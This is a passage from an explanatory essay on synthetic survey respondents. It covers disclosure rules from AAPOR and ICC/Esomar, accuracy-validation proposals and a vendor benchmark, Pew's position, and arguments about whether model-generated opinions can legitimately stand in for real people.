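Professional bodies have mostly responded with rules about disclosure. AAPOR's members amended their code in June 2026 to say that AI-generated responses are not "participants", and that terms such as "poll" and "survey" should not be used to describe data created with AI. Researchers who mix human and synthetic respondents must say so, explain how they generated the synthetic answers, and report the number of human ones.

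The ICC/Esomar (2025) code, which the International Chamber of Commerce publishes with the research association Esomar, is less strict about language. It requires researchers to tell clients when they use synthetic data or personas and how much human oversight there was. The public must also be told if AI or synthetic data played a significant role in published findings. Researchers must be open about any ways their data don't represent the target group well.

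Such rules prevent a company from passing off a model's output as a poll, but a fully disclosed synthetic sample can still be wrong. In *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research*, Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026) propose rules about accuracy. They distinguish between using models to explore ideas, to stand in for a human sample, and to predict how people will respond to a policy or product. They note that researchers often cite success at exploring ideas as evidence that models can predict people's responses.

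When synthetic respondents are used to make predictions, Kutzner and colleagues want to compare their answers with what people actually do, because people often don't do what they say they will. A household might tell a pollster it would charge its car at night for a lower price, then keep charging it at six in the evening. Four further checks cover the average answer, the spread of answers, reactions to the wording and order of questions, and the relationships between answers. Researchers would report every result by subgroup and decide in advance how much error they would accept.

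A synthetic respondent can fail these checks by being too consistent. In one human study, the correlation between satisfaction with life in general and satisfaction with one part of it was 0.32 or 0.67, depending on which question came first. A model whose answers showed the same correlation in either order would misrepresent how people respond to surveys.

Four of the seven researchers behind this proposal work at Artificial Societies, a company that sells synthetic populations. The *Artificial Societies Benchmark*, which comes entirely from the same company, turns the proposal into 11 tests. Chidichimo and colleagues applied the tests to nine models using 20 sources of human data, and found that more detailed profiles improved predictions for some models and worsened them for others. The benchmark has no general pass mark, and researchers choose the tests that suit their purpose.

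That flexibility makes sense because a pretest and an election forecast need different evidence, but it also lets a seller decide which failures matter. Judging synthetic respondents by behaviour may also suit the company, because human surveys often predict behaviour poorly. The standard is still demanding, and Kutzner and colleagues know of no synthetic sample that researchers have tested against behaviour outside laboratory tasks and economic games.

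The AAPOR task force has different interests, since its members include people from Gallup, Pew and other organisations that conduct human surveys, along with academics and staff of Microsoft and Meta. Rothschild and colleagues rank synthetic responses as the riskiest of the main uses of AI in surveys. They recommend including at least some human respondents in any study that replaces people with models, which would also make prediction-powered inference possible.

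Claudio Novelli, a researcher at Yale, has proposed rules for political parties that depend more on what is at stake. Karpas (2026), in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, reports that Novelli's team would rule out synthetic focus groups for learning how voters make sense of politics. A party could use them to try out messages in an internal meeting, but not to decide whether to join an alliance. A mistake in the meeting would do little harm, and the party could correct it before it reached voters.

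Some organisations refuse to use synthetic opinions. In *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*, Deane (2026) states that only real people answer Pew's surveys and that Pew does not use AI to create or model public opinion. Pew's researchers may use AI to write code or sort written answers into categories, and it tests synthetic respondents only for research. 50+1, a website that combines polls, excludes any that contain AI-generated respondents.

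None of these rules can guarantee that a synthetic sample will be right about a new question. The accuracy tests depend on existing human data, and a model may pass them on one subject and fail them on another. If the answer matters, researchers still need to ask some people the new question.

### Would accuracy be enough?

Like Wang and colleagues, some pollsters would object to replacing people with models even if the models became accurate. Courtney Kennedy, who oversees Pew's survey methods, accepts in Pew's *Q&A* that AI may eventually imitate people's answers more closely. But she maintains that polling is still supposed to mean asking real people what they think, because it gives the public a voice and tells leaders about hardships they might otherwise miss. *What is "Synthetic Sample"*, a statement by the research company Verian, makes a related point about the legitimacy of real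 answers when research informs public policy.

On this view, taking part has a value that an accurate estimate doesn't capture. A person can refuse to answer, change their mind or object that the question misses the point. The AAPOR and Esomar codes protect the right to decline, but people represented by a synthetic respondent can't exercise that right through it. They may not know that anyone has published an opinion in their name.

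A national poll may ask 1,000 people and draw conclusions about everyone else, so requiring each person to speak for themselves would rule out ordinary polls too. A more defensible requirement is that respondents belong to the group and that everyone in the group had a chance to be asked. A random survey can come close to meeting this requirement, but a synthetic one cannot, however accurate it is.

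Synthetic opinions could also change the opinions they are meant to describe. Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns at Syracuse University, told Karpas that politicians might learn from AI what the public supposedly thinks and then repeat it to the public. Futurism's *Chat, Who's Gonna Win the Election?* quotes a similar warning from Recht and his co-author Leif Weatherby. Human polls can influence opinion too, but if people adopted a view that a model had wrongly attributed to them, the error might become harder to detect because later surveys would seem to confirm it.

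These objections are much weaker against pilot studies, in which synthetic answers help prepare a survey of real people. Rothschild and colleagues describe researchers having a model complete a draft questionnaire many times to find confusing wording or a combination of answers that sends respondents to the wrong question. People still get to answer for themselves, and the questionnaire they receive is better. A mistake by the model might waste researchers' time, but it would not appear in the published results as someone's opinion.

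The case for using models to represent groups that surveys rarely reach is less convincing. Rothschild and colleagues expect synthetic responses to be least accurate for the groups that are most expensive to reach. A synthetic estimate might also make the gap in the data look filled, which would weaken the case for paying to interview anyone. Supporters can still argue that a rough estimate is better than leaving these people out, especially if a decision will affect them anyway.

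For these groups, a model may be more useful for planning a survey than for answering it. Rothschild and colleagues suggest that synthetic responses could help researchers decide which groups need more attention in the human sample. A team could also test its questions on a model and spend the money saved on interpreters, home visits or longer fieldwork, which would give the people who are hardest to reach a better chance of answering for themselves.
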